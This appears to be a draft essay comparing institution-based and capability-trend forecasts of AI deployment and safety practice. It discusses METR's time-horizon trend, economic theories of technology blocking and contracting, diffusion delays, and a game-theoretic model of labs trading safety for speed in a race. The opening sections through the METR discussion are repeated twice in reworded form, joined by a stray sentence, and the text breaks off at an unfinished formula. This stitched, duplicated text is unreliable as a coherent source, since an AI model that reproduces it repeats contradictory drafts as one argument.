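# Forecasting AI Deployment and Safety Practice from Institutions Rather than Capability Trends

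## What is being forecast, and what are the two ways of forecasting it?

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and what people, companies and governments will do with them. Most published forecasts start from a measured technical trend and extend it. The trend may be scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), the amount of computation used in training, or the length of the tasks that models complete. This method is called capability extrapolation, or trend-line forecasting. Another method starts from institutions: the laws, agencies, company charters, hiring patterns and government contracts that surround the technology. Which method works better depends a good deal on what the forecaster wants to know.

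In December 2026, the most capable models can finish software tasks that take a human expert about a working week, but they still do worse than people at open-ended work that needs judgment (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). In November, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, put the likely arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Such an AI would be good enough that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give it up.

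### Capability, deployment and safety practice

The phrase "AI progress" covers three outcomes that can advance separately: capability, deployment and safety practice. For a model that reads chest X-rays, capability is how well it performs on tests, such as how often it finds the tumour in a set of images with known answers. Deployment is the model's release and use, including whether a regulator clears it, whether hospitals buy it, and whether radiologists use it once it is installed. Adoption, the share of workers, firms or people who use AI, is one measure of deployment. Safety practice is what the developer does to limit harm, which includes testing, disclosure, safeguards, outside audit, and delaying or restricting a release. A model that reads X-rays very well can go unused for years, and its developer may or may not have let outsiders check how it fails.

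In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report that hardly anyone was using "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, nearly a year after the first ones came out. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI's GPT-5 began to choose the model for the user. The capability already existed, and a change in the product increased its use. Narayanan's slides on the same thesis, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Capability extrapolation measures the first, which is methods and capabilities (a language model). The later stages are products (a code editor with AI in it), early adoption (individuals making simple apps) and adaptation, when habits and organisations change around the technology.

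Safety practice does not follow from model capability, since two companies with equally strong models can treat them very differently. They may differ in what they disclose, for example. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the author and investor Ramez Naam writes that OpenAI has published detailed data on how its models handle employees' real work and that Google is beginning to, and he criticizes Anthropic for not doing so. He also says Anthropic made METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, redact the most compelling evidence from a report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. This is a critic's account of one kind of disclosure, but charts of model capability would not help anyone predict it.

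### A trend line in detail: METR's time horizon

METR also produces the trend line that AI forecasters rely on most. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) said that, despite its flaws, it was the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding.

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR collects more than a hundred self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a computer can score. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. The AI model then makes six attempts at every task. Finally METR fits a logistic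 curve, which is S-shaped, to the relation between a task's length and the model's chance of success. With length on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon: at t = h the chance is exactly one half. An 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter. If β were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours would have an 80% horizon of one hour.

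The time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, not by how long the model runs, which is usually several times less. A two-hour horizon means the model succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks, not that it has an even chance on each one. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are closer to those of a new hire or a freelancer than to those of someone who has worked on the project for years.

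To make a forecast, researchers plot each model's horizon against its release date and estimate the doubling time. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated it at 196.5 days for the whole series, which starts with models from 2019, and 130.8 days for the period since 2023. That same month Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, used the series to predict the longest horizon at the end of the year. As Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Because recent growth might be faster, she raised her median to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. The forecast depends heavily on the period chosen, since a year of growth from five hours gives about 18 hours at the slower doubling time and 35 at the faster one. By early March,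 Cotra already thought her forecast was much too conservative.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR's previous tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it added longer ones. Faisal, relaying a report in The Information, puts the latest horizon at about one human work week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. If that rate continued for twelve months, the horizon would reach about ten work weeks.

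In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's calculation while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exactly known. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons themselves were less certain: a systematic error as large as the usual spread between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 up or down. That is tolerable for a forecaster, because a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, or a bit over four months at the current pace. The units may be a worse problem. Using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty climbs steadily elsewhere on the scale. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller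 advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the human times in the new task set are also estimates, because few people will take a week-long test.

Forecasting a date from the horizon trend requires choosing a threshold. The AI Futures Project has used the series to predict an "automated coder", an AI for which the leading company would sooner lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the spring, Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% horizon this would require from three years to one. On a plain exponential with his four-month doubling time, that change brings the date forward by about six months without any new measurement. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They also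 define this capability by a hypothetical choice. Whether a company would actually lay off its engineers is a question about deployment, and the answer also depends on labour law, customers and the board.

AI systems can also perform worse at real work than on tests. Naam compared time horizon estimates derived from METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google have released about tasks inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. He considers objections, including that some of the internal tasks may be impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead. If internal horizons grew as fast as METR's, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of five doublings, or about a year and a half. But by Naam's figures, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October.

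It would be tempting to count this as a point for institutions, but I think that would be a mistake in the bookkeeping.

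## What is being forecast, and what are the two ways of forecasting it?

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do at some future date, and what people, companies and governments will do with them. Most published forecasts extend a measured technical trend, such as scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), the amount of computation that developers use for training, or the length of the tasks that models complete. This method is called capability extrapolation, or trend-line forecasting. Another method starts from the institutions that surround the technology: laws, agencies, company charters, hiring patterns and government contracts. Which method works better depends a good deal on what the forecaster wants to know.

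As of December 2026, the most capable models can finish software tasks that take a human expert about a working week, but they still do worse than people at open-ended work that needs judgment (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). In November, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). This is an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI.

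### Capability, deployment and safety practice

The phrase "AI progress" covers capability, deployment and safety practice, which can advance separately. For a model that reads chest X-rays, capability is what it can do in tests, such as how often it finds the tumour in images with known answers. Deployment is its release and use, including whether a regulator clears it, hospitals buy it and radiologists use it once it is available. Adoption, the share of workers, firms or people who use AI, is one measure of deployment. Safety practice is what the developer does to limit harm, which includes testing, disclosure, safeguards, outside audit, and delaying or restricting a release. A model that reads X-rays very well may go unused for years, and its developer may or may not have let outsiders check how it fails.

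The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that hardly anyone was using "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, nearly a year after the first ones came out. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI's GPT-5 began to choose the model for the user. The capability already existed, and a change in the product increased its deployment. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan on the same thesis, divides the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Capability extrapolation measures the first stage, methods and capabilities (a language model). The later stages are products (a code editor with AI in it), early adoption (individuals making simple apps) and adaptation, when habits and organisations change around the technology.

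Model capability does not determine safety practice, since two companies with equally strong models can treat them very differently. For example, the author and investor Ramez Naam complains that OpenAI has published detailed data on how its models handle employees' real work, that Google is beginning to, and that Anthropic has not. Naam (2026) also writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic made METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, redact the most compelling evidence from a report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. This is a critic's account of one kind of disclosure, but charts of model capability would not help anyone predict that disclosure.

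### A trend line in detail: METR's time horizon

METR also produces the trend line that the AI Futures Project long relied on. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) called it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding, despite its flaws.

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR collects more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a computer can score. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. The AI model then makes six attempts at every task. Finally METR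 fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the relation between a task's length and the model's chance of success. With length on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon: at t = h the chance is exactly one half. An 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter. If β were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours would have an 80% horizon of one hour.

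The time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, and the model typically finishes several times faster. A two-hour horizon means a 50% success rate across two-hour tasks, not on each one. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are closer to those of a new hire or a freelancer than to those of someone who has worked on the project for years.

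To forecast, one plots each model's horizon against its release date and estimates the doubling time. In January, METR (2026) put this at 196.5 days for the whole series, which starts with models from 2019, and at 130.8 days for the period since 2023. That same month Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, used the series to predict the longest horizon at the end of the year. As Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She thought recent growth might be faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. The choice of period makes a large difference, since a year of growth from five hours gives about 18 hours at the slower doubling time and 35 at the faster one. By early March she thought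 her forecast was much too conservative.

METR's newest results appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. The previous tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so METR added longer ones. Faisal, relaying a report in The Information, says the horizon is now about a human work week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, a horizon of one work week would grow to about ten work weeks in twelve months.

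METR's estimate of the doubling time is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's calculation while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, which METR treats as exactly known. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant tried. However, a systematic error as large as the usual spread between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down. That is tolerable for a forecaster, because a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, or a bit over four months at the current pace.

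The units may be a worse problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but climbs steadily elsewhere on the scale. Equal distances on the chart therefore don't represent equal progress, and going from 3 minutes to 30 was a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Faisal also notes that most of the human times in the new task set are estimates.

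To get a date from the horizon series, a forecaster must choose a threshold. The AI Futures Project has used the series to predict when there will be an "automated coder", an AI for which the leading company would sooner lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the spring Daniel Kokotajlo, impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, cut his estimate of the 80% horizon this would require from three years to one. On a plain exponential with his four-month doubling time, that change brings the date forward by about six months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. Their definition of this capability also relies on a hypothetical choice about deployment, since whether a company would really lay off its engineers depends partly on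 labour law, customers and the board.

Performance on tests can also differ from performance at work. Naam compared estimates derived from METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google have released about tasks inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. He considers objections, including that some of the internal tasks may be impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead. If internal horizons grew as fast as METR's, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of five doublings, or about a year and a half. But by Naam's figures, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October.

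Most of this gap probably reflects what the tests leave out, since it also appears at OpenAI and Google, which have every reason to use their own models and don't need a regulator's permission to do so. A trend forecast can be wrong for reasons other than institutions, so anyone who attributes the error to institutions has to show that they predict it.

### Institutions as predictors

The economic historian Douglass North described institutions as "the rules of the game in a society", including both formal rules, such as statutes and contracts, and informal ones, such as professional norms. He distinguished institutions from organisations, so a law is an institution and the ministry behind it is an organisation. For forecasting, it makes sense to count the bodies that enforce a rule as part of the institution, because a rule that nobody enforces is a poor guide to behaviour. An institutional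 variable is a measurable feature of an institution, in this broader sense, that a forecaster uses as a predictor. Four such variables bear most directly on AI.

| Variable | Meaning | An indicator to look up |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory capacity | A government's ability to write, staff, monitor and enforce rules, as distinct from having rules on paper | Technical staff at the agency that enforces the country's AI rules |
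| Lab governance structure | Who owns an AI company, who can dismiss its leaders, and which internal bodies can stop a release | Who elects the majority of the board, according to the company's charter |
| Talent mobility | The movement of skilled AI staff between companies, countries and government | Share of a lab's research authors who list another employer a year later |
| State-industry ties | Contracts, shareholdings, subsidies, export controls, lobbying and shared personnel that link governments and AI companies | Yearly value of a company's government contracts, from procurement records |

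Institutional features such as formal powers and headcounts are easier to record than to interpret. A charter may give a board the power to dismiss a chief executive, but that doesn't show whether a dismissal would last. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within a week. Headcounts have a similar weakness, since fifty engineers can do less than ten if only the smaller group has the authority to demand documents.

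The two kinds of predictor also differ in whether they vary mainly over time or between places. METR's time horizon for the best model changes every few months but is the same for everyone, and hospitals in Lyon and Houston can often buy the same system. The horizon can help predict when a use becomes possible, but it cannot explain why one hospital uses the system and the other does not. Agency staffing and company charters differ from place to place and may not change for years, so they are better suited to explaining who adopts AI and who is careful with it than to predicting the month in which either happens.

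### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that AI outcomes can be predicted from institutions has weak, middle and strong forms, and people arguing about it often mean different ones.

The weak form of the claim is that a forecaster who already has the METR chart would make smaller errors by also looking up the four institutional variables. This is hard to reject, and trend-line forecasters partly accept it. The AI Futures Project assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown" for its 2027 date, and whether governments and companies slow down depends on institutions. However, the variables may not measure anything precisely enough to help.

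The middle form of the claim is that institutions predict deployment and safety practice better than capability trends do. To support it, forecasts based on institutions would have to beat extrapolations from deployment data as well as from METR's chart. Lifland and his co-authors already use AI companies' revenue as one way to forecast coding automation. If last year's adoption figure plus last year's growth predicts next year's adoption, a regulator's staffing tables may add little to the forecast.

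The strong form of the claim is that institutions predict AI outcomes in general, including capability, better than capability trends do. Funding, export controls or an enforced pause could someday make this true. But predicting better than the trend is hard, because the measure it tracks has grown exponentially since 2019, and its estimated doubling time barely changes when outsiders redo the statistics.

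### The main positions

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, so institutions set the pace of its impact however fast capabilities grow. The AI Futures Project holds that capability sets the pace once AI automates AI research. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi also emphasize institutions, but with a different argument. They object to forecasters who assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of work, will dissolve human institutions.

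Some writers combine the two views by applying them to different periods. In the joint statement *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), who come from both camps, agree that AI behaves like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, if it does, and that high benchmark scores before then will not mean that real work has been automated. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned two months earlier that mixing the two worldviews risks inconsistency, since each rests on a different account of how technology changes society. In the joint statement, both camps avoid this problem by leaving the long run open and agreeing on near-term measures, including independent audits, transparency from developers and more government capacity to track what AI can do.

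## Why would institutions decide how AI is used and how safely it is built?

Institutions could shape AI in several ways, and a forecaster would look for different evidence of each. Rulers may block a technology that threatens their hold on power. Firms may refuse to rely on a system if no contract or court settles who is liable for its mistakes. Organisations may need years to reorganise their work around a new tool. Competing developers may take less care over safety unless a rule stops them. Economists developed the arguments about rulers and contracts well before modern AI, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork.

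### Who blocks a new technology

*Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that groups block major changes mostly to protect their political power rather than their income. It finds few cases in which economic losers stopped a major change, and even the Luddites, skilled weavers who lost their work to machines, failed. It also argues that a group strong enough to stop a technology could usually let it in and take a share of the gains, so the group has a good reason to block the technology only if it might lose political power.

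Their model has an incumbent who controls both the government and a monopoly, and a rival with a better way of making the same product. The incumbent can pay a cost C to keep the rival's technology out. It then stays in power with probability q. If it lets the technology in, it stays in power with probability s, which is no higher than q. It blocks when

(q − s)R + Π − sX > C

where R is what it can collect from citizens while in power, Π is its profit from the old technology, and X is the tax it could raise from the rival. Suppose R is 100, Π is 10, X is 15, C is 5 and q is 0.9. If s is also 0.9, the left side comes to −3.5, and the incumbent lets the rival in even though its own business disappears. If s is 0.5, the left side is 42.5 and it blocks. The business at stake is the same in both cases, and only the risk to its power has changed.

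In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), Acemoglu and Robinson add that elites block new technology when they are fairly well entrenched but still afraid of being replaced. Elites who feel safe adopt it because they have little to fear from it, and those who face strong competition adopt it because they would probably lose office otherwise. Threats from abroad make blocking less likely, since a country that falls behind technologically is easier to invade.

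Their main case is industrialisation in the nineteenth century, but the theory also has implications for AI. Workers whom AI displaces would not stop it unless they also had political power, for instance through votes or control over professional licences. A government that fears a foreign rival's AI would block AI less. A somewhat insecure government might welcome AI in factories but restrict it in news and messaging, where it could help opponents organise. In *Nobel Lecture*, Acemoglu (2025) links his work on institutions to the choice between technologies, which suggests looking at the kind of AI a society gets as well as the amount. To use the formula, a forecaster would need to know q and s in advance, but nobody measures how likely a government thinks it is to survive a technology. Acemoglu and Robinson also describe their explanation of why some elites blocked railways and others didn't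 as speculative.

### Contracts and liability

A hospital that wants software to decide which emergency patients to see first can't write a contract covering everything that might go wrong. The economist Oliver Williamson built a theory around this problem. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) explains that all complex contracts are incomplete because people have limited foresight. The gaps do little harm if the buyer can easily switch suppliers. They become dangerous when the buyer has made investments that lose their value outside the relationship with one supplier, which Williamson calls asset specificity. A hospital that has retrained its nurses and rebuilt its records system around one company's model is in this position. The company could then raise the price or replace the model with one that behaves differently.

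Buyers and sellers can reduce the danger with what Williamson calls credible commitments, such as disclosure, auditing and agreed procedures for settling disputes. Sometimes a seller's good reputation is enough. Without such commitments, he expects some buyers to settle for a generic product, others to do the work in-house, and some deals never to happen. The hospital might use an ordinary chatbot to draft letters, build its own triage software, or leave triage to the nurses.

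Liability fits Williamson's argument well, though his lecture is not about AI or liability law. A hospital will hesitate to use an AI model if it can't tell whether it, the software company or the doctor will pay when a patient is harmed. Williamson also notes that the credibility of a commitment varies with the political jurisdiction, which is one reason hospitals in two countries might treat the same model differently.

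Williamson knew that economists could use transaction costs to explain anything after the fact, so he predicted in advance which transactions would take place in markets and which inside firms. He reports that by 2006 researchers had run more than 800 empirical tests, with broadly favourable results. A similar prediction for AI is that firms will first hand over tasks where mistakes do little damage and switching is easy, and will hand over consequential tasks only once audits, insurance or clear liability rules are available. Comparing the dates of those handovers with the dates the safeguards became available would test this. If firms hand over consequential tasks first and sort out liability afterwards, the theory predicts timing poorly.

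### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about how long AI takes to move from the laboratory into society. Their original essay of April 2025 divides this process into invention, innovation (turning a method into products) and diffusion. Each stage has its own delays, and the stages feed back into one another because developers learn what to fix by watching people use the product.

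Narayanan and Kapoor expect the delays to be longest where errors do the most harm. In earlier work, they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used simple statistical techniques that were decades old, and none used transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. They think safety is a major reason, since it is hard to anticipate how a complex model will fail outside testing. Their example is a sepsis-detection tool from the health-software company Epic, which seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting that a doctor had spotted the sepsis.

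AI also learns more slowly when the task is dangerous. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, as better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, but this took more than two decades because developers could expand each round only as far as was safe. Regulators add further requirements. For example, the American Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices. Even where safety matters less, habits change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey, now more than two years old, in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. They expect AI's full economic effects to take decades, as electricity's did.

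Some of this delay has technical causes. Epic's tool failed for a technical reason, and a better model or a better test could have fixed it. If unreliability is what keeps AI out of hospitals, we could use a good trend line for reliability to estimate roughly when that will end. But retraining staff, redesigning jobs and obtaining approval can take just as long when the model is excellent. The diffusion argument therefore favours institutional forecasts only where approval and reorganisation cause more of the delay than unreliability does. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the reasons for these lags need more empirical work.

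### A model of the safety race

All of this concerns deployment. For safety practice, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI.

In this model, n teams race to build AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. With e = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and with e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race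 when µ is large, but when µ is small a team can greatly improve its chances of winning by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own choice. The simplest case is the one where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so it gains εse/µ. The cost is a greater risk of disaster if it wins, which it does one time in n, so it loses ε/n. The two balance at s = µ/(en), and the chance of disaster is

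1 − µ/(en) if µ < en, and 0 otherwise.

If each team knows only its own capability x, weaker teams take more risks. Writing k for en − e + 1, a team chooses safety x/k, up to a maximum of 1, and the chance of disaster is

1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) if µ < k, and kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the leader's margin Δ over the runner-up matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. By staying behind it gets (1 − e)s. These are equal when s = Δ/e, so that is the most safety the leader can afford, again up to 1. The chance of disaster is

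1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e, and 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.

If two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2 know nothing about either team's capability, both choose complete safety because µ equals en, and there is no risk. If each knows only its own capability, k is 2 and each sets its safety at half its capability. The higher of two random draws between 0 and 2 averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the chance of disaster is 1/3. If both capabilities are public, the formula gives a chance of 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or 5/12. The table shows this case and three others.

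| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | µ | Risk if no capabilities are known | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if all are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |

In this model, reducing enmity never raises the risk. Adding teams usually does, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With e = 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to come first among five. The risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities. Making capabilities public usually raises it, though the last row of the table shows that it can also lower it. Public measurements such as METR's time horizon give labs some of this information about one another.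 These findings don't cover publishing a lab's safety practices, because the model only considers information about capability.

The percentages aren't forecasts, because no one knows the real values of µ and e. The model offers a list of things that institutions can change. Mergers and export controls may change the number of teams, relations between states may change enmity, and disclosure rules change the information teams have. Armstrong and colleagues think little can be done about µ, which depends largely on the technology.

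The model also leaves out a good deal, including government regulation and the possibility that a team needs some safety for its AI to work at all. Both came up in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, where one reader suggested adding a regulator. This is easy to do in the version without information. In the five-team case in the table, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4. If a regulator enforced a minimum of 0.8, every team would choose 0.8, and the risk would fall from 60% to 20%. This result depends on regulatory capacity, because a minimum that teams could ignore would change nothing.

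Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic about such rules. They argue that companies race to the bottom when others bear the cost of accidents, and that the race stops once regulation makes the companies bear it. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo was careful and leads the industry, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. But this is one industry with a handful of companies, and they test their cars on public streets, where regulators can see crashes more easily than they can see what an AI lab does during training.

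### Research inside the labs

The best objection to this is that the most important use of AI may need hardly any diffusion. A lab can use its models to speed up its own research without waiting for hospitals, courts or other firms to adopt them. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that AI will enter a loop of improving itself within two to ten years. The resulting models would be capable enough to make arguments about what AI cannot do irrelevant.

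The theories above support this objection. Williamson's contracting problem nearly disappears when a lab is both the supplier and the customer, since a firm can settle internal disputes by giving orders. Many coding errors, unlike errors with patients, are easy to find and reverse, so the lab can learn quickly. And a politician who might want to block AI that threatens their position may not know what a lab is running internally. If institutions slow AI down mainly through contracts, approvals and resistance, they should slow it least inside the companies that build it. This internal use has already begun, and METR's report on Anthropic was about how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

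Misuse also bypasses the delays of diffusion. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, explaining that their diffusion argument is about labour markets. An attacker can do harm without reorganising a company, so their argument about misuse depends on whether defenders can keep up.

One reply to the argument about research is that labs still need things they don't control. Narayanan and Kapoor mention computing power, cost and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas, which AI might not fix. They expect automation of AI research to increase gradually. Some knowledge also requires experiments on people or organisations, and societies limit how fast anyone may run those. Labs need funding too. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes a few corporations leading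 AI research, backed by banks, venture capital and government agencies. Investors eventually want revenue, which depends on customers who do face the delays of diffusion.

Governments can also act on labs directly. Kapoor and Narayanan cite American export controls on chips, the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk and rumours of licensing. They think such measures tempt the US government partly because its ordinary policymaking works badly, and the executive branch can order a company to act more easily than it can get many agencies to cooperate. A government with little regulatory capacity might therefore intervene drastically, so forecasters shouldn't take weak capacity as a sign that it will leave labs alone.

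I doubt that this reply fully answers the objection. Shortages of compute and money can slow a lab without preventing the loop, and compute is one of the trends that capability forecasters already extend. Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that foreign rivals can match the best models within months, which makes restrictions hard to sustain. If so, intervening against one lab may affect who automates research first more than when it happens. Narayanan and Kapoor's other answer is that even unlimited progress in methods would still have to be built into products and widely adopted before it changed the economy. The AI Futures Project would respond that a sufficiently capable AI could do much of that work itself, a claim that evidence about today's hospitals can't settle.

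The two camps agree on a fair amount about the period before strong AGI. According to an abstract of the joint statement by Kapoor and colleagues, both expect that through at least 2029 AI will keep failing at some routine real-world tasks and remain unsuitable where very high reliability is required. They still expect its economic impact to be comparable to the internet's. They also agree that developers can't rely on training alone to make AI safe, and that no one should let AI improve itself unmonitored. That last point means both want institutions to have some say over what happens inside the labs. By the AI Futures Project's forecast, though, this period may be short. In November 2026 the group said a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development.

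### AI as a social technology

In their May 2026 essay, Farrell and Shalizi call AI a social technology, meaning a systematic way of reorganising relations between people, like markets and bureaucracies. They question the view that AI arrives from outside and then meets institutions. Markets, bureaucracies and AI all work by simplifying. A price reduces everything about a product to one number, a census puts people into categories, and a language model summarises the patterns in a very large body of text. Each simplification loses information, and the choice of what to lose benefits some people over others.

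Farrell and Shalizi apply this to the idea that AI will replace officials with agents that carry out a leader's orders exactly. Much of an official's job is to balance goals that have no common measure, such as helping the unemployed now against stimulating the economy, and there is no agreed score for a machine to maximise. Officials also respond to the tools that others use to watch them. China's central government has judged provincial officials by economic statistics, which the officials have learned to manipulate. If Beijing used language models to assess them instead, Farrell and Shalizi expect officials to start writing documents with the model in mind. Whether Beijing or the officials would gain depends on details that a capability benchmark doesn't measure.

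This gives institutions a large role, but it doesn't make them good predictors. Farrell and Shalizi write that the consequences of AI are impossible to predict and that researchers should study them as they happen. Jedlička criticises scenarios that extend current trends without allowing for organised opposition, and concludes that social conflict widens the range of plausible futures. If they are right, adding institutions to a trend line may make a forecast more realistic but less certain.

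## How can the two kinds of forecast be compared and combined?

Forecasters can measure whether institutions improve a forecast, but the result depends on what they are trying to predict. Suppose they want to forecast the share of firms that use AI in fifty countries, yearly for three years. The 150 figures will differ partly because some countries use more AI than others, and partly because AI use is rising everywhere. Institutional variables can help predict the differences between countries, and capability trends the rise over time. Whichever source of variation is larger in the data will make its predictor look more useful. Forecasters partly control which is larger through their choice of countries and years.

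### An example with invented figures

To separate the two kinds of variation, we can write adoption as a sum:

y(i, t) = m + a(i) + g(t) + e(i, t)

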